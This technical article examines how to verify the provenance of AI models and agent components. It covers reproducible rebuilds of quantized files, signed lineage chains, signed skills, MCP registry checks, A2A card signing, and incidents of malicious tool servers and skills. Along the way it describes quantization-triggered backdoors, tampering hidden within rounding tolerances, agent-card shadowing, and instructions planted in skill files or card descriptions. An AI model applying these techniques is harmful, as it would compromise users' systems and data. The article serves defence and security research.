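Debian, a major version of Linux, saves a description of the build environment with each package, as Levsen (2026) explains in *reproduce.debian.net*. Independent machines called rebuilders use the description to rebuild the package, then compare the result with the copy Debian distributes. In May 2026 they could reproduce 97.2% of the packages for standard 64-bit PCs in Debian's next release. Most failures come from timestamps and folder names that end up inside the package. Five or six rebuilders check Debian, and Levsen wants more, so that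 users don't have to rely on the one he runs.

Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that the project now keeps new packages out of the next release if rebuilders can't reproduce them, along with existing packages that stop being reproducible. In a follow-up message, Paul Gevers of the release team allowed for exceptions. He also distinguished tests that deliberately vary the build conditions to find weaknesses from tests that recreate the original conditions and check the files users receive. He considers the second kind the one that matters to users.

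Other software is further behind. In August 2026, the Python registry PyPI still had no defined way to make reproducible builds, according to *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI* (Cannon, 2026).

Like build provenance, a rebuild takes the source code as given, so insecure software remains insecure, as Levsen points out.

### Which quantized models an outsider could rebuild

Liu and Tsai applied Debian's approach to GGUF files. They describe a conversion as

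Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

where T is the conversion and the letters stand for the following:

- Q is the quantized file.
- W is the full-precision weights.
- θ is the recipe, which sets the number format for each part of the model.
- C is the calibration input, here the importance matrix.
- M is everything else in the file, such as the tokenizer and chat template.
- E is the environment, meaning the version of the quantization software, the compiler that built it, the type of processor and the settings for arithmetic.

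Their measure, the Independent Verifiability Rate (IVR), is the share of files that an outsider can rebuild exactly:

IVR = (files that an outsider can rebuild bit for bit) / (files examined)

In August 2026, one study took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and excluded two that contained no model weights. For each of the other 198, it examined one file's header and the model card, the page where a publisher describes a model.

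| Finding | Repositories out of 198 |
|---|---|
| All inputs available, with a record of the environment | 0 |
| Source weights and calibration data obtainable | 148 |
| The same, counting only repositories that include a full-precision GGUF file | 111 |
| Model card names the version of llama.cpp, the usual quantization software | 19 |

The IVR was therefore zero, but this overstates the problem. GGUF has no field for the build environment, so no publisher could have passed by filling in the file's metadata properly. An outsider can also guess a missing setting and check whether the digests match. The figure of 148 is somewhat inflated because, for a repository containing a quantized fine-tune, it treats the parent model's weights as the source, and nobody can rebuild the file from those.

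### The rebuilding trial

Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight files from four of the repositories, all published by bartowski, who documents more than most publishers. The models were versions of Alibaba's Qwen with 0.8 to 7 billion parameters, each in a 4-bit and an 8-bit format. Using only the source weights, the importance matrix and the details on the model card, they could rebuild one of the eight.

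Two settings were missing. The first was the exact mixture of precisions. The cards gave the format as "Q4_K_M", which stands for a standard mixture, but the publisher had changed the mixture for some models. Liu and Tsai could copy the actual choices from the header of the published file.

The second was floating-point contraction, a compiler setting that affects how the processor computes a × b + c. The processor can round after the multiplication and again after the addition, or round only once at the end. With three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.57 − 5.61 gives 0.0100 with two roundings, because the product 5.6211 becomes 5.62 before the subtraction. With one rounding, it gives 0.0111.

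Real computers keep far more digits, so the differences are tiny. But if two scales have almost the same error, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and a new scale can change every code in the block. With default settings, compilers combined the two operations on arm64 processors (used in recent Macs) but not on x86 processors (used in most PCs). Two honest volunteers, one with a Mac and one with a PC, could therefore publish different files.

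With both settings supplied, seven of the eight files matched on x86 and five on arm64. The comparison covered only the weights, because the software also writes local folder names into the file. The file that failed on both architectures came from an older version of llama.cpp that adapts to the exact processor it is built on, and none of the six configurations tried reproduced it. The other two arm64 failures were harmless, because all-zero blocks had received different codes with the same meaning.

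The trial is small and mostly covers one publisher's Qwen models, though two files from an IBM Granite model also matched on x86. The problem is fixable. In a separate test, turning contraction off produced identical files on both processor types for all four formats, with no measurable effect on quality in the one model checked. As of September 2026, llama.cpp's developers had not accepted a proposal to turn contraction off by default.

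### Why the calibration data has to come with the file

Publishers could save space by naming the sample text and letting others recompute the importance matrix. Liu and Tsai tried this with the smallest Qwen model, using the same text and software version. None of the matrix's 186 entries matched exactly. They typically differed by only about 0.005%, but quantizing with the recomputed matrix changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors (the arrays that hold its weights).

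The publisher therefore needs to release the matrix itself and include its digest in a signed record. Without the digest, someone could later swap in a different matrix and make a genuine file look forged.

### Why a close match isn't enough

A verifier who can't reproduce a file exactly might accept one that is nearly the same. Liu and Tsai tested how much tampering could go undetected among the normal differences between legitimate builds. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, an attacker could make almost 2 million small, randomly placed changes before Liu and Tsai's statistical test detected them.

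A targeted attack needed far fewer changes. Slightly changing the weights for a single word made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and every change was small enough to pass as rounding. The error tolerances in Sharif's IETF draft would have the same weakness.

Rebuilding a random sample of blocks doesn't help much either, because it can miss a few bad blocks, just as replaying a sample of training steps can miss a few false ones. In a 7-billion-parameter model, which has about 27 million blocks, the verifier would have to rebuild about 810,000 to have a 95% chance of catching at least one of 100 bad blocks. The verifier would probably also need to download all the original weights to confirm that the inputs were genuine, so it would be simpler to rebuild the whole file.

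### What the quantizer should sign

A dishonest volunteer's signature is as valid as an honest one's, so Liu and Tsai want the volunteer who converts a model to sign a list of inputs instead: the digest of the source weights, the recipe, the calibration data, the environment and the other components. Anyone could then repeat the conversion. Those who did would publish their signed results in a transparency log, so people with small computers could benefit without repeating it themselves.

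Before quantizing a model, the volunteer usually converts the laboratory's signed safetensors file to a full-precision GGUF file. This conversion also needs checking, because otherwise the volunteer can insert the backdoor there. Liu and Tsai reproduced the conversion exactly for the one repository where they tried it.

Exact rebuilding can't detect source weights that were malicious from the start. An attacker can prepare weights that behave well at full precision and badly after quantization. At scale 0.050, for example, every weight between 0.275 and 0.325 gets code 6. The attacker can first train a harmful model, then move its weights within such ranges until the full-precision version seems harmless. Quantization restores the harmful behavior, and every honest rebuilder gets the same harmful file. Liu and Tsai ran published code for such an attack on a small model without success, but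 other researchers have made it work. Anyone testing a model for safety should therefore test the quantized file that people will run.

### Fine-tunes, merges and adapters

Exact rebuilding suits quantization because the conversion is short and involves no training. Other derived models are harder to rebuild.

| Derived model | How someone makes it | Can an outsider rebuild it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | Trains the original weights further on new data | Rarely, because the data is often private and GPU training may not repeat exactly |
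| Merged model | Combines the weights of several models by a formula | Sometimes, if the author publishes the formula, all the parents and any random seed |
| Adapter | Trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original alone | Rarely, but the original weights remain checkable |

Publishers could distribute adapters separately from the base model more often. If a company does so, the consumer can check Heron-8B against the laboratory's signature and the adapter against the company's, and has to take only the adapter's training on trust. If the company instead merges the adapter into the weights and releases a single model, the laboratory's signature no longer matches.

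### Chained signatures

When nobody can repeat the work, the next best evidence is a signed statement from whoever did it. CoSAI describes three maturity levels for model signing. At the first, a producer signs a model as a single object. The second, called "Signature Chaining and Lineage", adds signed links between a model and its dependencies. The third adds detailed records that software can check against a company's rules.

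At the second level, the volunteer signs the quantized copy and names the root digest of Heron-8B as its source:

Heron-8B (b46d..., signed by the laboratory) → quantized copy (19fe..., signed by the volunteer)

The consumer checks the volunteer's signature, reads the source digest from the record, and checks that the laboratory signed a model with that digest. If a company later fine-tunes the quantized copy, it adds another record to the chain. If the laboratory discovers a backdoor in Heron-8B, anyone whose model has a complete chain can find out whether that model descends from Heron-8B.

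As in Sharif's chain of records, a signer can name a false source. Rebuilding a quantized model from the named source can show that the claim is false, but the consumer of a fine-tuned model has to trust the company or ask for the stronger training evidence described above.

Chains also have gaps. CoSAI expects companies to use models whose suppliers sign the files but provide no lineage, and recommends partial checks in those cases. This is practical, but the consumer's software should show where the chain stops. Otherwise a model with one signed link could look as well documented as a model with a complete history.

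### Declared parents and statistical tests

Most models have no signed chain linking them to their source. Hugging Face lets publishers name a model's parent in a field called `base_model`, but the field is optional and the site doesn't verify it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites research that found no documented parent for more than 60% of the models on the site.

Statistical tests compare the models themselves for evidence that one descends from the other. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, whereas two models trained from different random weights have little in common. Bin Adil and Aamir's program, modelDNA, samples weights at the same positions in two models and measures how similar they are. A 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against its source and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The program combines this score with three other comparisons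 and reports a match if the estimated probability is at least 90%, or inconclusive evidence if it is between 50% and 90%.

They tested it on models whose makers had documented the parent:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct parent ranked first | 13 of 13 |
| Unrelated pairs wrongly reported as a match | 0 of 107 |
| Lowest probability for a true parent | 94% |
| Highest probability for an unrelated pair | 66% |

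These are good results, but the test was small. Even if all the pairs were independent, zero errors in 107 would be compatible with a false-positive rate of nearly 3%, and 13 successes in 13 with a detection rate of only about 80%. The pairs reuse the same models, so the real uncertainty is greater. Hugging Face had 2.9 million repositories in July 2026, so a scan of them all that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would produce 2,900 false positives.

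The program can also estimate how much each parent contributed to a merged model. For Monarch-7B, whose author had published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, it estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. But the user has to supply the right candidate parents. When the candidates for a descendant of Monarch-7B did not include its true parent, the program assigned much of the weight to a grandparent.

Other tests give mixed results. Researchers often report the chance that a related pair of models scores higher than an unrelated pair, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) reached 1.0 on its benchmarks by comparing weights, and also classified ten public Llama 2 models correctly. *TokenPrint* (2026), which compares the tokens that models favour, scored about 0.85, so it would score the unrelated pair higher in roughly one comparison in seven.

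### What lineage tests miss

A company can train a new model on another model's answers, a method called distillation. The new model may behave much like the old one, but its weights show no relationship to the old model's, so no test of weights can detect the copying. Someone can also try to hide a fine-tune by rearranging its weights without changing its behaviour. One of modelDNA's four comparisons is designed to withstand this, but Bin Adil and Aamir don't claim that it will stop a determined attacker. They also warn that a 4-bit copy can be indistinguishable from a light fine-tune.

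Many tests can't determine which model came first. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) notes this limitation in an earlier method that compares two models' predictions, using unrelated models as a baseline. If Heron-8B resembles a competitor's model, the laboratory needs other evidence that it wasn't the one copying. A logged signature would help, because its timestamp shows the laboratory had those weights by a certain date.

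*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test that works even when the suspected copy is available only as an online service. Models retain stronger traces of text they saw late in training. If the laboratory shuffled its data randomly, traces of that order in the competitor's model are evidence that it was copied from Heron-8B, because an independent model would match the order only by chance. To show that it didn't invent an order to fit the competitor's model, the laboratory can commit to the order before the competitor releases anything, for example with a signed Merkle root over the data in training order.

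### A mistaken accusation

In January 2026 the head of the Korean company Sionic AI accused a competitor, Upstage, of building its Solar Open 100B model from GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese model. KoreaTechDesk reported that the evidence was a 96.8% similarity between the two models' LayerNorm weights, which rescale signals inside a network. At the time, Upstage was competing in a government-backed programme that was about to eliminate one of five teams, according to Digital Today.

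The number meant much less than it seemed to, because LayerNorm weights are mostly positive and close together, and any two lists like that have a high cosine, the usual measure of similarity. The lists (1.0, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1) and (0.9, 1.1, 1.0, 0.8), for example, have a cosine of 0.97, although one goes up wherever the other goes down. If the average of 0.95 is subtracted from every number, the cosine falls to −1, the lowest possible value.

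Sionic later acknowledged the problem. Its revised analysis, *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, explains that a high score is meaningful only when compared with the scores of other model pairs. For this reason, modelDNA reports the usual score for unrelated models next to each result.

### Cursor's undisclosed base model

In another dispute, in March 2026, the coding-tool company Cursor launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it had built it on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. VentureBeat reported that within hours, a developer had intercepted the traffic between Cursor's program and its servers and found the model's internal name. Cursor later admitted that it had used Kimi K2.5.

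eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reported that Cursor then confirmed the connection. A Cursor executive said that about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model had gone into the base and the rest into Cursor's own training. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) gives the same share but applies it to pretraining only, which is a different claim. Outsiders can't check either version. Cursor had a commercial licence through a partner company, so the criticism was mainly about the lack of disclosure.

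Customers couldn't have used modelDNA to determine Composer 2's base model, because they had access to Composer 2 only as a service and couldn't read its weights. A chain of signatures would have revealed the base model only if Cursor had chosen to include it. A name in Cursor's network traffic revealed it instead, and Cursor could easily have changed that name.

Cursor later published a paper on how it trained Composer 2. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, the company started from Kimi's open weights, trained them further on a large collection of code, and then used reinforcement learning on simulated coding tasks. It used the same method for Composer 2.5 but has not disclosed the additional training data, so customers know which model Cursor started from but not all the data it added.

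## Agents assembled from skills, tool servers and remote services

Cursor's customers run Composer 2 as one part of a coding agent. An agent combines a model, written instructions, tools that let it act, and permission to use those tools. These parts often come from different producers and can change at different times.

Suppose a small shop builds an agent to answer customers' email. One part of the agent is a skill, a folder of instructions and scripts for a particular task.

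| Part | In the shop's agent | What a signature can cover | What can change after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The quantized Heron-8B | The weights and chat template | Nothing, if the shop keeps its own copy |
| Instructions | A text file on how to treat customers | The file | Other text the agent reads as it works, such as a customer's email |
| Skill | A folder for writing refund letters | Every file in the folder | Anything the skill downloads or asks someone to install |
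| Local tool server | An npm package that sends email | One version of the package | The next version, and any dependency the shop hasn't pinned |
| Permissions | Access to orders and to the shop's email account | The settings file | The rights that the email provider gives the account |
| Remote service | A parcel tracker run by another company | Its address and description | All of its code |

The shop could list everything except the parcel tracker in one signed manifest, and the root digest would identify that exact set of parts. The manifest could hold only an address for the tracker, so the shop would be in much the same position as someone who downloads a dataset published as links.

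### NVIDIA's signed skills

In May 2026, NVIDIA announced a public catalogue of "verified" skills, which teach agents to use its software. NVIDIA used "verified" to mean that it had catalogued, scanned, signed and documented the skill. It described the signing as an experiment.

The signature is a detached OMS signature over the whole folder. In the layout that NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* gives, the refund skill would look like this:

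```
refund-letters/
|-- SKILL.md         (instructions for the agent)
|-- scripts/         (programs it can run)
|-- references/      (documents it can consult)
|-- assets/          (templates and other files)
`-- skill.oms.sig    (signature over everything else)
```

To verify a skill, the consumer needs the folder, the signature and NVIDIA's root certificate, `nv-agent-root-cert.pem`. A consumer who follows the instructions downloads the certificate from the same GitHub repository that holds the skills, a weakness NVIDIA's model catalogue also has.

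NVIDIA recommends strict verification for production use, but both sample commands in its announcement ignore unsigned files. This sets a bad example, because a skill contains programs. If the `refund-letters` skill has a signed script that imports `json`, a standard Python module, Python by default looks for the module in the script's own folder first. An attacker who adds a `json.py` file there can make the signed script run their code, and a check that ignores unsigned files will still pass. Strict verification would reject the folder because of the unsigned file.

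Signing comes last in NVIDIA's release process. NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills* describes the current order:

| Step | What happens | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan | A program called SkillSpector looks for risky code, hidden instructions and access that the skill's purpose doesn't require | The scanned files contain no warning signs that it recognises | New tricks, and files outside the scan |
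| Duplicate check | Software compares the skill with others in the catalogue | Whether the catalogue already has something similar | Whether either skill is any good |
| Live evaluation | Agents attempt a set of tasks in a sandbox, with and without the skill | Whether the skill improved the results | How it performs on other tasks |
| Skill card | The author states the owner, licence, uses and known risks, and someone reviews the card | Who is responsible and what they claim | Whether the claims are true |
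| Signature | NVIDIA signs the folder | The folder hasn't changed since then | How thorough the earlier steps were |

The order matters because the signature then also covers the card and the benchmark report in the folder. But NVIDIA slightly overstates what the signature shows when it describes it as evidence that this is the artifact its reviewers saw. If someone edits a script between the review and the signing, the signature will cover the edited script. Recording the root digest at the end of the review and comparing it with the digest at signing would reveal such an edit.

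There is a wider gap between the scan and the signature. SkillSpector scans a subset of the folder that leaves out the evaluation files, among others, while the signature covers every file. A malicious script in the evaluation folder could therefore carry NVIDIA's signature without having gone through the scanner. A cautious consumer can verify the complete folder first and then install a copy without the evaluation files. (Deleting them before the check would make strict verification fail.)

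The live evaluation tests for skills that are harmless but still make an agent worse. NVIDIA had only planned this step in May, but now considers a skill ready for release only if it improves the agent's results. The skill's author supplies the tasks, so a good score may partly reflect a convenient choice of tasks.

NVIDIA's example skill card is for a skill that uses cuOpt, its route-planning software. A developer can look up who wrote the skill, what it connects to and whether anyone has tested the underlying software on real routes. NVIDIA concludes that nobody has to audit each installation by hand. I think this relies too much on the card, which is a signed description and doesn't restrict what the skill's scripts can do.

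### What an entry in the MCP registry binds

The shop's email tool is an MCP server, and the shop might find it in the official MCP registry. The registry doesn't hold the software itself. A publisher submits a file called `server.json`, which names the server and points to a package stored elsewhere. If Heron's laboratory published an email tool, part of the file might look like this:

```
{
  "name": "io.github.heron-lab/mail",
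  "version": "1.4.0",
  "packages": [
    { "registryType": "npm",
      "identifier": "heron-mail",
      "version": "1.4.0" }
  ]
}
```

The registry checks that the publisher controls `io.github.heron-lab`, using the proofs of namespace control described earlier. That check alone would not stop a stranger from listing the laboratory's package under the stranger's own name. Because an entry can also contain MCP Registry settings for starting the program, the stranger could choose settings that send data to the wrong place.

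The package therefore has to point back to the entry. For npm, the package's own description file, `package.json`, must contain a matching line:

```
"mcpName": "io.github.heron-lab/mail"
```

Only someone who can publish `heron-mail` on npm can add that line to it. A match shows that the holder of the registry name and the holder of the package agree on the connection. MCP Registry's *Package Types* gives the rule for each kind of package:

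| Package | How it points back to the entry | Does the entry fix the exact bytes? |
|---|---|---|
| npm | The `mcpName` field | No, it relies on npm not to let anyone replace a published version |
| PyPI, NuGet or Cargo | A line in the README file, which the author can hide in a comment except on Cargo | No, for the same reason |
| Container image | A label inside the image | Only if the entry gives a digest instead of a movable tag |
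| MCPB, a ready-to-run bundle on GitHub or GitLab | It doesn't, though its address must contain "mcp" | Yes, with a SHA-256 digest |

Unlike the other formats, MCPB fixes the file with a digest but has no required check that the entry's publisher had anything to do with making it. The client program, not the registry, compares the digest with the downloaded file before installing it.

The registry flaw fixed in version 1.7.9 was in the check on container images. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-45781* (2026), the registry looked up the label on the site that stored the image. If that site rejected the lookup because it had received too many requests, the registry skipped the comparison and accepted the entry. For the other package types, it treated a failed lookup as an error.

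### Remote servers

The parcel tracker has no package for the shop to inspect. The `remotes` section of its `server.json` lists a web address, as in the example in MCP Registry's *Publishing Remote Servers*, and the agent sends its requests to that address.

The MCP Registry documentation states that the registry doesn't verify who controls the address listed for a remote service. Publishers prove control of a GitHub account or a domain when they log in, but even those who use a domain can list an address on a different one. StackOne, a software vendor, contradicts this by telling publishers that a server named after a domain must run on that domain, so some consumers probably believe that servers are restricted this way. Several publishers can also list the same address under different names, and no entry shows that the service's operator approves of it.

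The shop can make the missing comparison itself by checking the entry's name against its address. If the entry is called `example.parcels/tracker` and the address is on `parcels.example`, the publisher controlled that domain when they logged in. An encrypted connection then shows that the agent's requests go to whoever holds the domain now.

Even then, the shop has no evidence of which program answers the requests. The version number in the entry is a label that the publisher typed. The operator can replace the code after the shop tests it, or treat the shop's test requests differently from its customers'. The operator could offer hardware attestation of the running program, but somebody would still have to read that program's code.

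A client can save the descriptions of a remote server's tools and raise an alarm when they change. This protects the agent from new instructions in the descriptions, but not from a service that changes its behavior while keeping its descriptions the same. The shop would benefit more from limiting what the agent sends. A parcel tracker needs the tracking number but not the rest of the customer's email.

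### Signed agent cards

Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google developed, lets one agent hand a task to another. The operator of an A2A agent publishes an agent card, a file that lists the agent's name, operator, abilities, login requirements and web address. Other agents usually find the card at `/.well-known/agent-card.json` on the operator's domain.

*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes two attacks identified by security researchers. In shadowing, an attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the web address, so work goes to the attacker. In context poisoning, the attacker hides instructions in a card's descriptions, which the receiving agent's model then reads.

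Version 1.0 of the A2A specification permits operators to sign their agent cards and recommends that clients verify at least one signature before trusting a card, but it requires neither. In AG2, a toolkit for building agents, developers have to turn on signing and verification separately, according to its *Card Signing* documentation.

An operator who does sign a card goes through these steps:

1. Remove the `signatures` field, along with most fields that hold only default values.
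2. Put the rest in a canonical form, with the fields in alphabetical order and no unnecessary spaces.
3. Write a header that names the signature algorithm and the key (`kid`). The header can also give a web address where clients can download the public key (`jku`).
4. Sign the header and the card together.

If B stands for an encoding that turns bytes into plain characters, the signature is

σ = Sign(sk, B(header) ‖ "." ‖ B(card))

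The client repeats the first two steps on the card it received and checks the result against the signature. The rules for default values are intricate. In the specification's example, the signer drops an empty list of extensions but keeps an empty list of skills, because the skills field is required. If the signer's and client's programs apply such a rule differently, they will compute different bytes, and the client will reject a genuine card. OMS avoids this problem because its signature covers the exact bytes it stores.

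The weak point is the key used to check the signature. The client can take it from its own store of trusted keys or download it from the `jku` address, but whoever writes the card chooses that address. An attacker who shadows the parcel tracker can sign the altered card with their own key and set `jku` to an address that serves it, and a client that follows any `jku` will accept the card. Clients should use only keys they already trust or keys from a domain they expected. Ghumare likewise separates checking a signature from deciding whether to trust the organisation behind the key.

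If a client downloads the card directly from the operator's domain, the encrypted connection protects it in transit. A signature helps most when the card comes through a catalogue, or when an intruder can change files on the web server but can't reach the signing key. The signature covers only the card, so the operator can replace the model behind the address without changing the card. An attacker can also sign a poisoned card of their own.

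### A proposed naming service

A2A has no standard registry, so each client has to decide which catalogue to use. Huang, Narajala and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Name Service (ANS)*, propose a common directory modelled on the internet's domain name system. An ANS name combines the protocol, the agent, its ability, its provider and its version, with room for an extra label:

`a2a://textProcessor.DocumentTranslation.AcmeCorp.v2.1.hipaa`

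To register, an operator sends these details with a request for a certificate. A registration authority checks the operator's identity and the details, and a certificate authority then issues a certificate that binds the agent's public key to its name. When another agent looks up the name, the service finds the record, checks the signature and certificate, and returns the address. Operators have to renew their registration, and the authority can revoke a certificate if someone steals the key.

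This design requires a certificate, which ties the key to a name that an authority has checked and so avoids the trouble with `jku`. The authority then has to decide who may call themselves AcmeCorp, and Huang and colleagues suggest a governing body similar to ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names.

The names also include claims about ability, such as "DocumentTranslation", and terms that suggest legal compliance, such as "hipaa", which refers to an American medical privacy law. A certificate could make both look verified when the authority had checked only the company's identity. The paper suggests that agents could prove their abilities with zero-knowledge proofs, but it is hard to see how an equation could express skill at translation. A smaller flaw in the format is that dots separate the parts of a name and also appear inside version numbers, so two programs could divide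 the same name differently.

### A tool server that turned malicious

In September 2025, the npm package `postmark-mcp` let agents send messages through Postmark, a service that companies use to send email from their software. The security company Koi found that the first 15 versions did only that. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a hidden copy of every message to an address belonging to the developer. He had copied the rest of the code from a genuine project of the same name.

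Koi estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen a day. It counted 1,500 downloads a week and assumed that a fifth were in active use, by about 300 organisations each sending 10 to 50 emails a day. Koi presents this as a guess, and it may well be too high. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* puts total downloads at just over 1,643, and automated scanners and mirrors account for some of the downloads of any npm package. ThaiCERT dates the malicious version to 17 September, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* says Koi published its findings on 25 September, so the copying had gone on for about eight days. By then the developer had deleted the package from npm, after Koi contacted him, but the deletion did not protect people who had already installed it.

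As with Mir2k's models, a signature would not have caught the change, because the publisher made it himself. The MCP registry's link between entry and package would not have caught it either, since he could have created both sides of the link. A consumer who remembered the first key or account would have seen the same one again.

Postmark stated afterwards that it had never published its MCP server on npm and that its documentation lists its official tools. Checking that list would have been the simplest and most effective safeguard, because a company that installed only listed tools would have rejected the package at version 1.0.0, long before anything was wrong with its code.

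Pinning would have protected users who already had a harmless version. If they had compared the code before updating, they would have had only one new line to read. Koi's scanner caught the package in a similar way, by flagging the change in behaviour between versions. A public blocklist could help only later, because OSV's entry for this package, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), dates from 26 September.

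Impostors still use the same kind of name. In June 2026, OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) recorded a package called `mcp-server-postgres`, which imitated an official server for the Postgres database. It sent the name of the victim's computer to a stranger as soon as npm installed it. Version 12 of npm doesn't run installation scripts by default, so it would have stopped this, but not `postmark-mcp`, which did its damage in normal use.

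### Malicious skills on ClawHub

ClawHub is a marketplace of skills for OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own computers. The Hacker News (2026) reported in February that a Koi audit of all 2,857 skills on the marketplace had found 341 malicious ones, or 12%. A researcher, Oren Yomtov, carried out the audit with the help of an OpenClaw assistant. Koi (2026) attributed 335 of the malicious skills to a single campaign, which it called ClawHavoc.

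By 16 February, ClawHub had more than 10,700 skills. Koi's count had more than doubled, to 824, but this was a smaller share of the marketplace, about 8%. Unit 42 cites Bitdefender, which found malicious code in about 17% of the skills it analysed from the platform's first weeks. The companies looked at different sets of skills, so the figures don't show a trend.

The ClawHavoc skills had ordinary purposes, such as summarising videos or tracking cryptocurrency, and professional-looking documentation. The "Prerequisites" section included instructions to install another program first. On Windows, this was a password-protected archive, whose contents antivirus software can't scan. On a Mac, users had to paste in a terminal command that downloaded a program to steal passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

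The skill contained an instruction to download the malware, not the malware itself. A signature over the folder would have covered that instruction but not the download, which the attacker could replace at any time. The campaign also used lookalike names, including 29 skills that used slight misspellings or variants of the name of ClawHub's own command-line tool.

Six skills were not part of the campaign. Three used much the same trick, telling users to download a fake tool or paste a command. Two others contained working code for searching a betting market, with one line hidden around line 180 that gave the attacker remote control of the computer. Koi suggests the attacker put it there because reviewers tend to concentrate on installation steps. The sixth claimed to report the weather but sent the assistant's stored credentials to an outside address.

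The table compares how the main checks would have worked, assuming that the attackers had signed their own files.

| Check | `postmark-mcp` 1.0.16 | ClawHavoc skills | Betting skills with a hidden line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid signature by the publisher | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Publisher controls the name | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Publisher is on the consumer's approved list | Rejects it, if the list follows Postmark's documentation | Rejects them | Rejects them |
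| Pinned earlier version | Protects existing users | No help, because they were malicious from the start | No help, for the same reason, as far as Koi's report shows |
| Scan or review of the files | Can find the added line | Can find the suspicious instructions, but not the malware | Can find the command |
| Sandbox around the agent | Little help, because the tool needs permission to send email | No help if a person runs the command outside it | Limits the damage, if it blocks unknown connections |

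An approved list works well against all three, but it would also exclude most of the honest publishers on ClawHub whom consumers don't know, and people use an open marketplace to get skills from such publishers. For those skills, consumers have to rely on scanning and review. A scan of the kind NVIDIA describes reads the written instructions as well as the code, which is important because the attack was in the instructions in 338 of the 341 cases.

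### The identity and authority of a running agent

Signatures on an agent's parts show where those parts came from, but not whose agent is making a request or what it may do. When the shop's agent logs in to the email provider, the provider determines both from a credential, such as an access token, and normally never sees the skills or the model.

Good evidence of one kind can therefore hide a problem with the other. Unit 42 points out that a malicious skill acts through the agent's own logged-in sessions. If the shop installs one, the email provider will receive requests with a genuine token from the shop's real agent and have no reason to refuse them. Conversely, an agent built entirely from signed parts may hold a token that lets it delete every order when it only needs to read them.

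A2A handles authority separately from the card. The server must authenticate every request and then apply its own rules about what the client may do. If an agent needs further permission halfway through a task, such as a person's approval before it deletes something, it pauses the task and asks. The specification recommends sending any new credential directly to the agent that needs it, because other agents in the chain could read a credential they relayed. Ghumare adds that the pause grants no permission, and that an agent must not assume a credential obtained for one step also covers later messages.

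Authority becomes harder to trace when agents start other agents. Suppose the shop's agent creates a temporary helper to deal with refunds, and the helper contacts the payment company. IETF's *A2A Trust* (2026), an individual draft from September, notes that no current standard defines how the payment company can verify that a legitimate agent created the helper, that the helper has no wider powers than its creator gave it, or that the template behind it is trustworthy. The draft proposes certificates for agents and their templates. Until such a system is in use, the shop can give the helper a separate short-lived token with a low refund limit, which the payment company can enforce without knowing the helper's origin.

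## Combining the evidence in one decision to accept or reject

By the time the shop has assembled its agent, it may hold a dozen manifests, name records, provenance statements and log entries. These can all be genuine and still fail to support each other. For example, a provenance statement may describe last month's build, or a signature may come from someone with no right to the name on the download page. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) notes the same problem in engineering generally, where a correct test can belong to the wrong version of the code.

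### How the pieces join

Take an artifact with root digest R that a producer publishes under the name N. The evidence joins up if three conditions hold:

- **Subject:** the provenance statement has R as its subject.
- **Signer:** the owner of N has authorised the identity that signed the manifest.
- **Inputs:** each input in the provenance statement has the same digest as an artifact with a valid signature of its own.

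| Missing link | How an attacker could use the gap |
|---|---|
| Subject | Steal the laboratory's signing key, sign an altered Heron-8B, and attach the genuine training record of the original |
| Signer | Register the abandoned `heron-lab` account and sign a malicious model under a new identity |
| Inputs | Fine-tune a backdoored copy of Heron-8B and record the input only as "Heron-8B" |

In OMS, R depends on the hash function, on whether the signer hashed whole files or shards, and on which paths the signer skipped. If the training platform and the signer use different settings, two accurate records of the same model won't match, and the subject link will fail. R covers the files' digests but not their names. An attacker could rename a chat template so that the loading software ignores it, and R might stay the same. Strict verification against the manifest would catch this, so R can't replace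 the manifest.

The signer link requires someone to keep a list of who may sign under each name, because an artifact's provenance is checked against expectations tied to its name, according to SLSA's *Build*, a guide to verifying artifacts. SLSA (2024) applies this to dependency confusion, an attack in which someone publishes a package on a public registry under the name of a company's internal package, hoping the company's software will fetch it instead. If the company has tied the internal name to one builder and one source repository, the attacker's package fails the check. Few registries help by signing what they deliver. According to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026), most signing schemes identify only the publisher, and the NuGet registry adds its own signature but doesn't enforce it by default during installation.

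Verification software has also failed to check the links between pieces of evidence. npm supplies some packages with two attestations, one that ties the file to a package name and version and one that gives its build provenance. OSV's *GHSA-r2xv-vpr2-42m9* (2023) records that slsa-verifier, a tool for checking them, didn't properly verify the signature on the name-and-version attestation. As Chainguard's *GHSA-r2xv-vpr2-42m9* explains, the digests in the two attestations didn't have to match, so an attacker could pass off a genuine but outdated version with known flaws as the current one. The attacker still couldn't fake the source or the builder, and slsa-verifier 2.4.1 fixed the problem.

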